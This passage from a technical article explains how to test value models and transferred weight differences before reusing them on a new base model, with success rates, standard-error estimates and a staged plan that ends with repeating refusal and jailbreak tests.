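A failed transfer can still be a useful starting point for training. Checkpoint 4 with checkpoint 1's difference added scored 27.5%, and further training on the same mathematics examples raised this to 77.8%. Training checkpoint 4 directly reached 75.7%. Part of the 2.1-point advantage may come from the extra training already contained in the difference. Training also converged faster when it started from a transferred difference, so a developer who has to retrain can save some computation.

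### What to test before reusing a component

Before reusing a value model, a team should measure the new base model without guidance. In the algebra and geometry example, the new base model's success rate is 75% without guidance and 64% with the reused value model. A team that compared the 64% only with the old base model's 60% would miss that the guidance lowers the new model's success rate.

The team can then repeat the earlier check of value scores against completions using the new model. The new model continues from several candidate tokens or blocks after each prefix, and the team checks whether the value model ranks those candidates correctly. Ten completions per candidate may be too few. If two candidates have true success rates of 60% and 90%, the measured difference has a standard error of 18 percentage points with ten completions each and 8 points with 50.

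A trial of the guidance itself should start with a large β, which limits the damage from wrong value estimates. It should also compare guiding one token at a time with guiding blocks of tokens. Training a small value model on the new model's text would show how much performance the team loses by keeping the old value model. If the vocabularies differ, the trial should include words that the two tokenisers split differently.

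To transfer a weight difference, the team should first compare the models' matrix dimensions and vocabularies, then test mixtures of the old and new base weights. If performance drops sharply partway between them, the transfer may fail. The team should then add a quarter, half and all of the difference and compare each result with the unsteered new model. These tests need to cover more than the skill the team wants to transfer, since the Llama 3.0 difference raised Llama 3.1's IFEval score by 47 points but lowered its MMLU score by 1.7. The Llama benchmarks in the table don't measure safety, so a team that relies on safety training in the old weights would need to repeat its refusal and jailbreak tests on the new model.
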